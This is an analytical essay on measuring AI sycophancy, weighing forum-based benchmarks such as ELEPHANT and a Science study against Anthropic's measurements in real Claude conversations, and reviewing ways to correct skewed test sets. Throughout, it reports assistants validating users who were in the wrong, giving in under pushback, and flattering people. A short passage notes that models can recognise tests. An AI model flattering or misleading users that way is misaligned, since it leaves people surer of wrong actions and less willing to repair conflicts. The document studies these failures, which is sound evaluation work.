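Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the case warrants. Researchers have measured it on posts from r/AmItheAsshole, and one AI company has measured it in private conversations with its own assistant. Few other findings from the forum can be compared with measurements from real use, so sycophancy is a good test of whether such findings carry over.

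The argument that they do not has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Forum posts differ from the requests that people bring to assistants.
2. Models behave differently depending on the features that differ.
3. Therefore, rates measured on forum posts do not carry over to real use.

The first premise is well supported for topics, since relationships dominate the forum but make up only 12 percent of requests to Claude for personal guidance. The conclusion is slightly too strong, because two skews can cancel out, making the measured rate correct by chance. Most of the argument depends on the second premise, which researchers can test by giving the same models different kinds of items.

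### Two studies built on forum posts

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They looked for three features in each reply. Validation means endorsing the user's feelings, indirectness means hedging instead of giving clear guidance, and framing means accepting the user's assumptions. GPT-4o marked each feature as present (1) or absent (0), both in the model's reply and in a human reply to the same item. A model's score is the average difference:

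S = average of (s_model − s_human)

A validation score of 0.50 means that the model validated users in 50 more replies per hundred than people did.

A fourth measure, moral sycophancy, uses 1,591 pairs of stories. Each pair contains a forum post with the verdict NTA and GPT-4o's retelling of it from the other party's side. A model counts as sycophantic if it answers NTA to both narrators. On average, the 11 models did this in 48 percent of pairs.

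Much the same team tested the same models for an article in *Science*, "Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They measured how often the models affirm what a user has done or plans to do.

| Items | Number | Affirmed by models | Affirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests for advice, from earlier studies | 3,027 | about 87% | 39% |
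| r/AmItheAsshole posts judged YTA | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Problematic action statements, from r/Advice | 6,560 | 47% | – |

The problematic statements are single sentences about doing something harmful, dishonest or illegal, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The human rate for the forum posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts where the top comment blamed the poster.

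The study's best-known result is that models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, a figure that O'Brien (2026) repeated for the Associated Press in *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’*. The figure is almost certainly in percentage points. The study's charts show differences from the human rate of 48, 51 and 47 points, which average 48.7, and a ratio would be impossible for the forum posts, where the human rate was zero. On the open-ended requests, people affirmed 39 percent of the actions, and models affirmed about 2.2 times as many. A 49 percent increase would have put the models at only about 58 percent. The average also seems to count the human rate on the problematic statements as zero.

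The 51 percent on forum posts is weaker evidence than it looks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title that models had to answer these posts with only "YTA" or "NTA". Random answers would side with the poster half the time, so a model that was bad at predicting the forum's verdicts would score about the same as a sycophantic one. The pairs in ELEPHANT are more informative, because random answers would be NTA for both narrators only 25 percent of the time. However, the pairs rest on the assumption that only one narrator can be in the right. If Nora and Tom each described the washing machine, NTA would be a reasonable answer to both.

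For the other two sets, GPT-4o classified the models' free replies, and the researchers dropped those that took no explicit position. For the median model, this left 885 of the 3,027 open-ended requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 statements. The 87 percent is therefore based on under a third of the replies. According to the preprint, counting the dropped replies in other ways gave the same overall pattern.

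### Rates and rankings across item sets

ELEPHANT allows a fairer comparison between kinds of item because it scores the same three features on the open-ended requests and on the posts judged YTA. The scores below are averages over the 11 models, in percentage points above the human rate. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how similarly the two sets rank the models (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

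| Feature | Open-ended requests | Posts judged YTA | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | +50 | +50 | 0.22 |
| Indirectness | +63 | +57 | 0.75 |
| Framing | +28 | +34 | 0.28 |

The averages barely differ between the open-ended requests and the YTA posts, which is evidence against the argument. But the results for individual models change a great deal, and the changes cancel out in the average. Gemini 1.5 Flash validated users 52 points more often than people did on the open-ended requests, but 1 point less often on the YTA posts. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 29 points above the human rate to 71, and from the least validating model to the second most. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend less than 4 points either way, so chance does not explain changes of this size.

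The low rank correlations are less certain than these two cases. Without Qwen, the correlation for validation would be 0.54, and several framing scores are so close that their order is partly due to chance. GPT-4o was the most indirect model on both sets and GPT-5 the least, but the order still changed more than in the tests by Li and by Zheng and Yang, where few models changed places. Those tests changed the mix of items within a benchmark, whereas a request for advice calls for a different reply from a confession of bad behaviour.

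*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found more consistent rankings when it ran three small open models through ELEPHANT and two older sycophancy tests. One of the older tests measures whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, and the other measures whether it echoes the user's opinions. OLMo 3 had the highest score on all three tests, tied with Tülu 3 on one. Scores ranged from 43 to 94 percent, depending mostly on the test. With only three models, though, the same one could easily come first each time by chance.

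An average also depends on which models the researchers include. In ELEPHANT, the four proprietary models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sided with both narrators in 23 percent of pairs on average, while the seven open-weight models did so in 62 percent. The overall average of 48 percent is therefore a poor guide for people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. All the models are also old. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang ran the pairs on DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers, and found less moral sycophancy.

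None of these item sets comes from conversations with an assistant. Even the open-ended requests had been answered by people on Reddit or by professional columnists. The close averages show that a result can carry over from one kind of published request to another, but they are weak evidence about private requests.

### Sycophancy in private conversations

The main evidence on private conversations comes from Anthropic's study of about 38,000 requests to Claude for personal guidance. An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

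These figures show how a skew in topics can change the measured rate of sycophancy even when the product and the grader stay the same. Relationship conversations are 12 percent of the total and have a sycophancy rate of 25 percent, so they contribute 3 points of the overall 9 percent rate, and the rate in the other conversations must be about 7 percent. A test made up only of relationship conversations would have overstated the rate for guidance as a whole by 16 percentage points.

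A test with invented conversations also found that sycophancy varied by topic. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user pressure eight recent models in 500 scenarios. The models failed most often in scenarios about family and friends and least often in those about science and technology. But a scenario's severity, which combined its stakes with how hard the user pressed, barely affected the failure rate. If this holds more widely, the forum's bias toward high-stakes posts would distort sycophancy scores much less than its bias toward posts about relationships.

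Wording matters too. When ELEPHANT rewrote the YTA posts in the third person, GPT-4o's validation score fell from 76 to 32 points above the human rate. On the open-ended requests, the same change lowered it only from 56 to 45. The second premise therefore holds for topic and wording, but perhaps not for stakes.

Anthropic also found that the rate was 18 percent in conversations where the user pushed back and 9 percent in the rest. Users pushed back in 21 percent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent in other domains. This difference can explain very little of the high rate on relationships, though Anthropic presents it as one reason. If pushback adds 9 percentage points wherever it occurs, 6 points more pushback raises the overall rate by only about half a point.

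Something else about relationship conversations must account for most of the gap. In one common pattern, Claude agreed that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, which could easily happen with a forum post. In another, Claude helped people read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness, which a test built from quarrels would probably miss.

### Why the figures cannot be subtracted

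Subtracting Anthropic's 9 or 25 percent from the 51 percent on forum posts would not isolate the effect of the forum, mainly because the percentages are shares of different groups. The forum had judged everyone in the forum test to be in the wrong, while many of Claude's users had done nothing wrong or were not asking about their conduct.

Suppose an assistant sides with 51 percent of the users who are in the wrong and is never sycophantic towards anyone else. If b is the share of users in the wrong, then

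overall rate = 0.51 × b

If b were 17 percent, roughly the share of r/AmItheAsshole posts with a final verdict of YTA, the overall rate would be 8.7 percent, almost exactly the 9 percent Anthropic found. The match is a coincidence, because nobody knows how many of Claude's users were in the wrong, and an assistant can also flatter people who are in the right. But the calculation shows that 51 percent on the forum and 9 percent in use could both be correct for the same assistant.

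The models were also different. Cheng and colleagues ran their tests in 2025, and the only Claude model among the 11 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Anthropic's conversations date from March and April 2026. The two teams also defined sycophancy differently. Anthropic's grader read whole conversations, in which an assistant has several chances to give in to the user. Anthropic also treats a confident verdict based on one side's account as sycophantic, even if the verdict might be right. In the forum test, siding with the user counted as an error only because the forum had blamed that user.

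Finally, Anthropic measured its own product and used its own model as the grader. It has a commercial interest in a low figure, and its staff checked only a small subset of the conversations by hand. But it published unflattering figures for relationships and spirituality, and it used the finding on relationships to train later models.

Anthropic could easily set up a fairer comparison by giving one version of Claude both the forum posts and the opening messages of real relationship conversations, then applying the same grader to all the replies. People would also have to judge which real users were in the wrong. If the sycophancy rate for those users still differed from the rate for the forum posts, that would be good evidence that the forum's cases are unusual.

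### What a single post leaves out

A model answers each test item with no conversation history, whereas Nora's assistant may remember months of her messages. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how such a history affects sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot set up for the study to ask their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then had five models answer advice posts from r/AmItheAsshole, with and without a participant's history, and measured how often the replies found no fault with the poster.

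The effect depended on the model and the form of the history. Adding a memory profile, a short summary of what the chatbot had learned about the user, raised agreement by a reported 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout did not change significantly with a profile, but its agreement rose by 25 percent with the full conversations. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either.

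Some of the increase in agreement did not depend on information about the user, since an artificial history that belonged to no participant raised agreement by 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout and 9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants' histories were also a poor match for the posts. For example, a student's questions about coursework would come before a stranger's story about a wedding. When the history and the dispute come from the same person, the effect could be larger, or the model could use the history to disagree more sensibly.

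*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares replies from chat websites with replies from the programming interfaces that researchers normally use, on 1,000 of ELEPHANT's YTA posts and 1,000 of its pairs. Sycophancy differed between the two, so a score obtained through a programming interface may be wrong for the public website, even on identical posts.

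Tests of single replies also miss what happens later in a conversation. In FIGS, 94 percent of the failures the grader cited came after the model's first reply. Not all real users argue for five messages, as the simulated ones did, but Anthropic's figures on pushback suggest that those who argue often succeed. Single-post tests leave out both user histories and later turns, which is reason to think they understate sycophancy in use. But testing only posters who were in the wrong overstates the overall rate, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

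### Whether warmth counts as sycophancy

Pulipaka and colleagues also object that ELEPHANT's validation score counts kindness as a fault, so a developer who tried to lower the score could end up with a cold assistant. To test this, they took 50 of ELEPHANT's prompts and had a model write two replies to each. Both replies opened with the same warm sentence and continued with the same reasoning, but one ended with a sound conclusion and the other with unearned agreement.

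| Scorer | Sound replies flagged | Flattering replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ELEPHANT, validation | 100% | 96% |
| ELEPHANT, framing | 10% | 88% |
| FIGS, sycophancy | 0% | 96% |

The validation measure could not distinguish the two kinds of reply. The framing measure did much better, but it failed in a second experiment where the replies also varied in style. It flagged 70 to 96 percent of the replies in each style, including replies that were cold but reached a sound conclusion.

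They then had the model write 200 replies with no sympathy, only commands and challenges to the user's assumptions. One user had discovered signs of an affair just after a death in the family. The reply told them to stop reading private letters and did not mention the death. ELEPHANT's validation score flagged only 2.5 percent of these replies, while the FIGS grader marked 56.5 percent as failing to respond properly to what the user had shared.

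The objection is convincing for validation, though the researchers wrote the replies to fit their own distinction and then used their own grader. It weakens ELEPHANT's comparison with people less, since people also validated users in 22 percent of their replies to the open-ended requests. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that validation can be appropriate. The objection does not apply to the 51 percent figure in the Science study, where models gave only a verdict. Pulipaka and colleagues did not test the measure based on pairs.

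If a user is upset and in the wrong, a good reply might comfort them and then disagree, but ELEPHANT would count the comfort as sycophantic. This changes what the forum posts can show about real use, because private conversations about grief or illness probably contain many such moments. A high validation score in those conversations would be even weaker evidence of flattery than it is on the forum.

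### From forum stories to participants' own conflicts

The Science study also tested how sycophantic replies affect people, first with forum stories and then with real conflicts. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves as the narrator of one of four stories adapted from r/AmItheAsshole. The forum's users had blamed each narrator, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the narrator's behaviour or criticised it.

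In a third experiment, 800 participants each recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were, on a seven-point scale, after affirmation than after criticism.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
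|---|---|---|
| Forum stories, with varied tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Forum stories, with varied source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participants' own conflicts | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects went in the same direction each time but were clearly smaller for people's own conflicts. Participants probably had firmer views about something they had lived through, so one conversation changed those views less. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether they used a single reply or a live chat, which may explain part of the gap.

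The real conflicts were also selected. People could take part only if they remembered something very similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. This requirement excluded 881 of the 1,713 people recruited. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous situations with fairly low stakes, partly to avoid distressing anyone, so the results may not hold for more serious conflicts such as a divorce.

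No experiment included a reply that neither affirmed nor criticised, so the figures show the difference between being affirmed and being criticised. The effect should be smaller when an affirming assistant is compared with a balanced one. Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no clear difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This supports the distinction in FIGS between comforting users and endorsing what they did.

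### The defence of skewed tests

Test builders can reply that a fair sample of conversations would contain too few serious cases to study. The best support for this reply is a separate Anthropic study of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments they do not really hold, or act against their own values. It calls this "disempowerment potential" and says sycophantic validation was the most common route to false beliefs.

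Severe cases occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. A random sample of 2,000 conversations, the size of the Science study's set of forum posts, would contain one or two severe cases involving false beliefs on average, and would have about a one in five chance of containing none. To find 100 severe cases involving actions, researchers would need to search about 600,000 conversations. User complaints would not reveal these cases, since users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more positively than usual.

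A stress test therefore needs a far higher share of severe cases than real use contains. This is a good reason to build skewed tests, but it only partly justifies using r/AmItheAsshole posts. Posts judged YTA over-represent people in the wrong, but most of their quarrels are much milder than Anthropic's severe cases, in which Claude confirmed delusions or wrote messages to partners that users later regretted. The problematic action statements, some of which mention self-harm, are closer in severity, but each is a single sentence that gives the model little context.

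Ordinary sycophancy is also common enough to study without a skewed test. At the 25 percent rate Anthropic found in relationship conversations, a random sample of 1,000 of them would contain about 250 sycophantic ones. Milder forms of disempowerment potential occur in one in 50 to one in 70 conversations, so a random sample of moderate size would include some of those too.

Stress tests create a further problem when their builders choose items by how models behave. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two scenarios for each combination of topic, rule and severity. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one of the two, they kept that one. The same model later failed 42.3 percent of the sycophancy scenarios in the finished test. Across all eight models, failure rates ranged from 26.2 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates show how the models respond to persistent pressure,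 but they don't estimate how often users encounter sycophancy.

Anthropic used a similar selection to check whether its training had worked. It had newer versions of Claude continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. If some of the original failures were Opus 4.6's own, the selection made that model look worse than it would on a fresh sample. OpenAI's prompts chosen from past misbehaviour predicted the direction of change in only 7 of 13 cases, which is another reason not to assume that sycophancy also halved in everyday use.

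### Which claims carry over

Forum posts are enough to show that assistants sometimes tell people who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong, and Anthropic's conversations show closely related behaviour in real use. The claim that affirmation makes people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise also carries over, at least in the direction of the effect, because it held for participants' own conflicts.

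The 51 percent figure does not carry over to real use, even for users who are in the wrong, because their histories, wording and conversation length could all change it. It is even less reliable as a measure of how often assistants flatter users in general. Comparisons between assistants and people are somewhat safer when the gap is large and appears on several item sets, as it does for indirectness in ELEPHANT.

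Model rankings also need support from more than one dataset. On the forum posts alone, Gemini 1.5 Flash would look almost free of excessive validation, but on ordinary questions it validated people far more than human advisers did. A developer choosing between two models for a general assistant should not rely on how they rank on r/AmItheAsshole posts. For an assistant that will mainly discuss relationships, the forum is a better guide, and a poor score there is a good reason to examine real conversations before release.

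## Ways to correct a skewed test set

A developer choosing a model for a general assistant could reweight results on forum posts, collect the posts differently, rewrite them as chat messages, or test on real chats instead. These methods correct different skews, and none corrects all of them.

### Reweighting the results

Reweighting keeps the test items but changes how much each one counts. An item of a kind that was twelve times as likely to get into the test set counts for a twelfth as much:

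estimated error rate = Σ [f(xᵢ) / w(xᵢ)] ÷ Σ [1 / w(xᵢ)]

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if the model got item i wrong and 0 if it did not, w(xᵢ) is the item's selection weight, and both sums run over the whole test set. Suppose 1,000 quarrels fall into three kinds, with these invented figures:

| Kind of quarrel | Share of target population | Selection weight | Items in test set | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
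| One side clearly at fault | 40% | 12 | 800 | 10% |
| Readers divided | 30% | 3 | 150 | 30% |
| Nobody at fault | 30% | 1 | 50 | 50% |

The model makes 80 + 45 + 25 = 150 errors, so its unweighted error rate is 15 percent. The reweighted rate is

(80/12 + 45/3 + 25/1) ÷ (800/12 + 150/3 + 50/1) = 46.7 ÷ 166.7 = 28%

which is the model's error rate in the target population. The correction makes the estimate less precise. Its 95 percent margin of error grows from about 2 points to about 5, mainly because 50 quarrels now represent 30 percent of the population. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), which applies this kind of correction to users' ratings of chatbot replies, warns that the estimate is "only as robust as its weakest subgroup".

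Researchers seldom know the weights, but they can estimate them by dividing each kind's share of the test set by its share of the target population, which requires outside data on the population. Anthropic's study of personal guidance could supply the population shares for topics, and Yudkin and colleagues' national sample could supply those for types of wrongdoing. There seem to be no comparable figures for how intense or ambiguous people's quarrels are, so reweighting cannot yet correct for either.

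Researchers have mostly tried the method on tests of knowledge and programming. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam-style questions, in three ways: counting every subject equally, counting every question equally, and doubling the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The models' scores changed, but their ranking did not, and the gap between the top two stayed between 9.8 and 10.7 points. This was a mild test, because the leaders were far apart and each subject's weight changed less than the weight of clear cases might in a test set scraped from a forum.

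*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) estimates weights from the text of the items, without sorting them into categories by hand. It uses a model's results on one programming benchmark to predict that model's score on another. A similar method could compare forum posts with a sample of real requests, without anyone having to grade replies to the requests. But if the posts and requests hardly overlap, a few unusual posts would get nearly all the weight.

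*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) formally states the conditions for this kind of correction. Every kind of case that occurs in use must have some chance of appearing in the test data, and a model must perform as well on a given kind of case in the test data as it does in use. Forum posts about health, for example, can violate both conditions.

The formula also cannot include a kind of case with a selection weight of zero, such as Nora's message about the timer plug, because there are no results to reweight. If such messages made up 20 percent of the target population, the three kinds of quarrel would contribute 0.8 × 28 = 22.4 points to the error rate, and the missing messages could add 0 to 20 more. The true rate would lie between 22.4 and 42.4 percent, and a larger sample of forum posts would not narrow that range.

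### Choosing posts differently

Researchers can avoid some skews when collecting posts, most simply by drawing them at random or taking all the posts from a certain period, instead of taking the most popular. Jain and colleagues selected posts by popularity in their study of how chat history affects sycophancy. From a page of posts whose writers the forum had blamed, they took the ten from the past year with the most comments, leaving out romantic conflicts and those that depended on a stage of life such as marriage.

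Sampling posts from across the range of scores prevents the highest-scoring ones from dominating a test set. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) used this method to choose realistic questions for an audit of Reddit Answers, a search tool that writes answers from Reddit threads. The researchers collected a year of posts from 20 advice and support communities through four of Reddit's listings (new, top, controversial and hot), then sampled from every quarter of the range of scores. However, three of the four listings favour posts that drew many votes, so the collection may have leaned towards popular posts before they divided it into quarters.

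Random sampling removes only the effect of votes on which posts a researcher picks. It does not correct for the earlier selection by posters and moderators.

Researchers can also fill gaps in a test set with items from elsewhere, but differences between the sources may then affect the results. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) uses dilemmas about care, fairness and loyalty to one's group from an existing dataset, and dilemmas about authority and purity from r/advice and r/relationship_advice. If a model handled purity worse than fairness, the cause might be the value or the style of the forum posts. Taking some dilemmas about every value from both sources would separate the two.

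Keeping the posts that divided readers would undo the effect of an agreement filter. These posts could be scored by comparing the model's answers with how the votes were split, or by using a rubric for good advice. Researchers should then report results separately for each level of agreement and intensity. In the example above, separate figures of 10, 30 and 50 percent are more useful than an average of 15 percent, because a developer who knows that her users' quarrels are mostly ambiguous can weight the results to match.

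Reporting results separately for each kind of post requires more posts. To estimate an error rate near 50 percent to within five points, a researcher needs about 384 posts of each kind. If some kinds are rare, she can collect more of them and then reweight the average to correct for the oversampling. This is the most reliable use of reweighting, because she set the selection weights and knows them exactly. Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for rare failures in chat logs.

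Baek and colleagues argue that benchmarks should also separate results by how people word their requests. An average over topics can hide a model's weakness on long, vague messages, because such messages occur in every topic.

### Rewriting posts as chat messages

Rewriting is meant to correct for the way forum users tell their stories. Jain and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each of their ten posts into a message of at most 100 words. The instructions told it to

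- change a romantic partner into a friend;
- leave the poster's age and gender unclear;
- remove any sign of whether the poster felt in the right;
- keep the important details;
- end with a natural version of "Was I wrong?"

The researchers planned to combine each story with different students' chat histories, so they wanted stories that any of their student participants might have sent. In one of the resulting stories, someone spending Christmas with a friend's family refuses to watch *The Sound of Music*. In another, someone asks a friend whose hair ends up in the food to wear a hairnet.

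These messages are shorter and calmer than typical posts, but they are still prepared for judgment. Nora's forum post about the timer might become:

> My flatmate does his washing at eleven at night and I get up at five. I've asked him to stop, but he works late. Would it be wrong to put a timer on the machine without telling him?

This is less than half the length of the post but still includes the question of blame. A rewriter working from the post could not produce the message she actually sent, because the post doesn't mention her sleeping problems or the make of the machine. Removing the poster's view may make a message less realistic, since people often tell an assistant that they were in the right.

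Rewriting a post can also leave it with a verdict that no longer fits. In another of the ten messages, someone comes home from work to find a friend's guests there until seven, asks for the visits to stop, and ends with "Am I wrong for wanting some quiet time after work?" Few people would call that wish wrong. But the forum had blamed the original poster, so Jain and colleagues counted any reply that found no fault as sycophantic. Without any chat history, 30 to 73 percent of replies to the ten messages found no fault, depending on the model. Some of those replies may have been fair judgments of the rewritten story. Having people judge the new text would fix this, though it takes far more work for ten thousand stories than for ten.

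Goyal and colleagues turned posts into search queries. The original posts had a median length of 162 words, and Reddit Answers refused about three-quarters of them when the researchers submitted them in full. They therefore used a small language model to keep only requests that a person "could plausibly type into a question-answering search tool" and rewrite each in about 40 words or fewer. One result was "Is it ever worth returning to a previous employer?"

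The test set includes exactly 500 queries from each community, selected from pools of up to 2,000 posts. That number was fixed in advance, so although it is at least a quarter of each pool, it does not show how many posts resemble something people would type. Two people checked 50 of the posts that the model had kept, and one accepted 84 percent and the other 88 percent. These percentages measure how often the model was right to keep a post, not the share of posts it kept.

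The screen is also a new selection step. It excluded posts that mainly vented and posts "so idiosyncratic or context-bound" that they contained no general question. That suits an audit of a search tool, but in a test of personal advice it would remove long stories about a bad day and many of the quarrels in which the right answer depends on the details.

Rewriting can skew a test set even when the rewriter tries to include every item. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different writing styles and dropped versions that failed a check on their meaning. The share of rewrites that passed varied with the difficulty of the question, so the remaining set could contain too many easy questions. To correct for this, the researchers sorted the original questions by how well models did on them, then reweighted the rewritten questions to restore the original mix. Anyone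 who rewrites forum posts could sort and reweight them by reader agreement in the same way, provided that some posts at every level of agreement survive.

### What happens when the person's circumstances disappear

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured what a test can miss if its questions contain no personal details. They used keywords to collect 1,452 Reddit posts about health and 1,248 about finance, then had language models pick out the posts that asked for advice and sort them into eight themes. GPT-4o wrote new questions that anyone could ask, based on the posts, and two researchers chose six for each theme.

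People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be ill, isolated and in debt. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the client. o3 then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a general user and once for a particular client.

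The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a general user, about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients, and between 5 and 6 for the least vulnerable.

Real users might avoid the problem by mentioning their circumstances, so the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. One version started with the facts ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, and another with the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither version fully eliminated the gap.

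The size of the drop is uncertain, because the researchers did not formally validate o3's ratings against human experts' ratings. The study's design also made a drop likely, since the highly vulnerable clients had several risks at once. But the drop appeared for all three models and in both domains, and is a good reason not to judge advice from the question alone. If a rewritten quarrel left out that Nora cannot afford to move, a reply telling her to give Tom an ultimatum would look safer than it was. A test can keep the short message, which may be realistic, and give the fuller story only to the grader.

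### Public chat logs

A collection of real chat messages has some chance of including one like Nora's, and no adjustment to a set of forum posts can create that chance. Two large public collections are WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was also collected through free public access to models.

These collections have their own skew. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) sorted both into the categories OpenAI's researchers had used for ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

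| Kind of request | ChatGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How-to advice | 8.5% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| Writing fiction | 1.4% | 7.1% | 6.0% |

Health and self-care questions are about five times as common in ChatGPT as in WildChat. People may hesitate to describe a rash or a failing marriage when they know strangers will read it. The conversations also date from different periods, so some of the gap may reflect changes in how people use chatbots.

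Researchers can correct these gaps, unlike the forum's zero weights. WildChat has millions of conversations, so the 0.8 percent about relationships still amounts to tens of thousands, and a researcher could give those more weight. The people who shared them may still differ from those who kept similar conversations private, and reweighting by topic would not correct for that.

Finding suitable messages takes work. The requests for advice that Baek and colleagues studied made up only 0.93 percent of the 1,768,604 English opening messages they started with. Most public conversations are also short. Jain and colleagues cite an average of 2.5 turns per user in WildChat, so the dataset contains little of the long history an assistant may have with a regular user.

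Chat logs also lack verdicts, so researchers would have to collect them. At the rate Chen and colleagues paid their participants, having 20 people judge each of 1,000 messages would cost about £19,500, which a research group could probably afford.

### Company logs

Conversations from an assistant's own users are closest to the target population. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI predicted misbehaviour from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations dated August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next reply, and graded that reply.

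Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and their method is also harder to recognise as one than ordinary benchmarks are. When they asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test or from real use, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of the material from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. The standard tests did not include forum posts, but a 400-word story that ends by asking for a verdict may be just as easy to recognise.

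Even this sample excludes users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which people might well choose for their most sensitive problems. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, covering forbidden content and actions such as deceiving the user about a tool. They did not measure whether a model gave good advice about a quarrel, although the same conversations could be used for that.

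Outsiders usually can't use such logs or check the results, but they can apply the method to WildChat. In 63.9 percent of comparisons, this correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often. That is better than chance (50 percent), but a weak basis for choosing a model. As a compromise, Anthropic has let outside researchers propose questions and test their settings on WildChat before the company's own tool analyses private Claude conversations. Anthropic says it did not steer the projects towards flattering results, but it still controls the tool and the data.

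### Conversations sent in through feedback buttons

Companies can look more closely at conversations that users submit through a feedback button, but few users press it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6 percent), and those ratings came from 2 percent of the conversations. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* cites response rates that differ 10- to 30-fold between groups of conversations.

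Some researchers analyze rated conversations separately from general traffic. *Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study, bases most of its analysis on a uniform sample of about 100,000 Bing Copilot conversations and uses a separate sample of rated conversations only to see what users liked. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, warns against comparing rates in rated conversations with rates in general traffic, but treats trends over time within the rated conversations as informative.

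Anthropic retested newer models for sycophancy on conversations that had also come in through the feedback button, so these conversations were selected twice. The company used a similar method for conversations about suicide and self-harm. That test measures whether a new model can recover from an older model's mistakes, and the conversations are well suited to this. Anthropic states that the test does not measure how likely Claude is to respond well from the start of a conversation.

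Feedback conversations can also affect studies that use a fair sample. Researchers often have a model classify private conversations so that no person reads them. When Anthropic compared such a classifier's labels with human judgments, it used conversations that users had chosen to share. If people mostly share conversations that went very well or very badly, the classifier may make more mistakes on ordinary ones, and the comparison would not detect those extra mistakes.

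### What a benchmark paper should report

Readers can judge a test set's skew only if its makers describe how they chose the items. A paper should report:

- the target population, stated narrowly enough to check, such as "adults asking an assistant about a conflict at home";
- the source, the dates, and the listing or search that produced the items, including whether it favoured popular ones;
- how many items remained after each step, and why the others were removed;
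- the number of votes per item and the spread of agreement, before and after any filter;
- the instructions for any rewriting, and whether people judged the new text or the old verdict was reused;
- scores and item counts for each level of agreement, intensity and clarity of wording, as well as the average;
- the kinds of request that could not have entered the test set at all.
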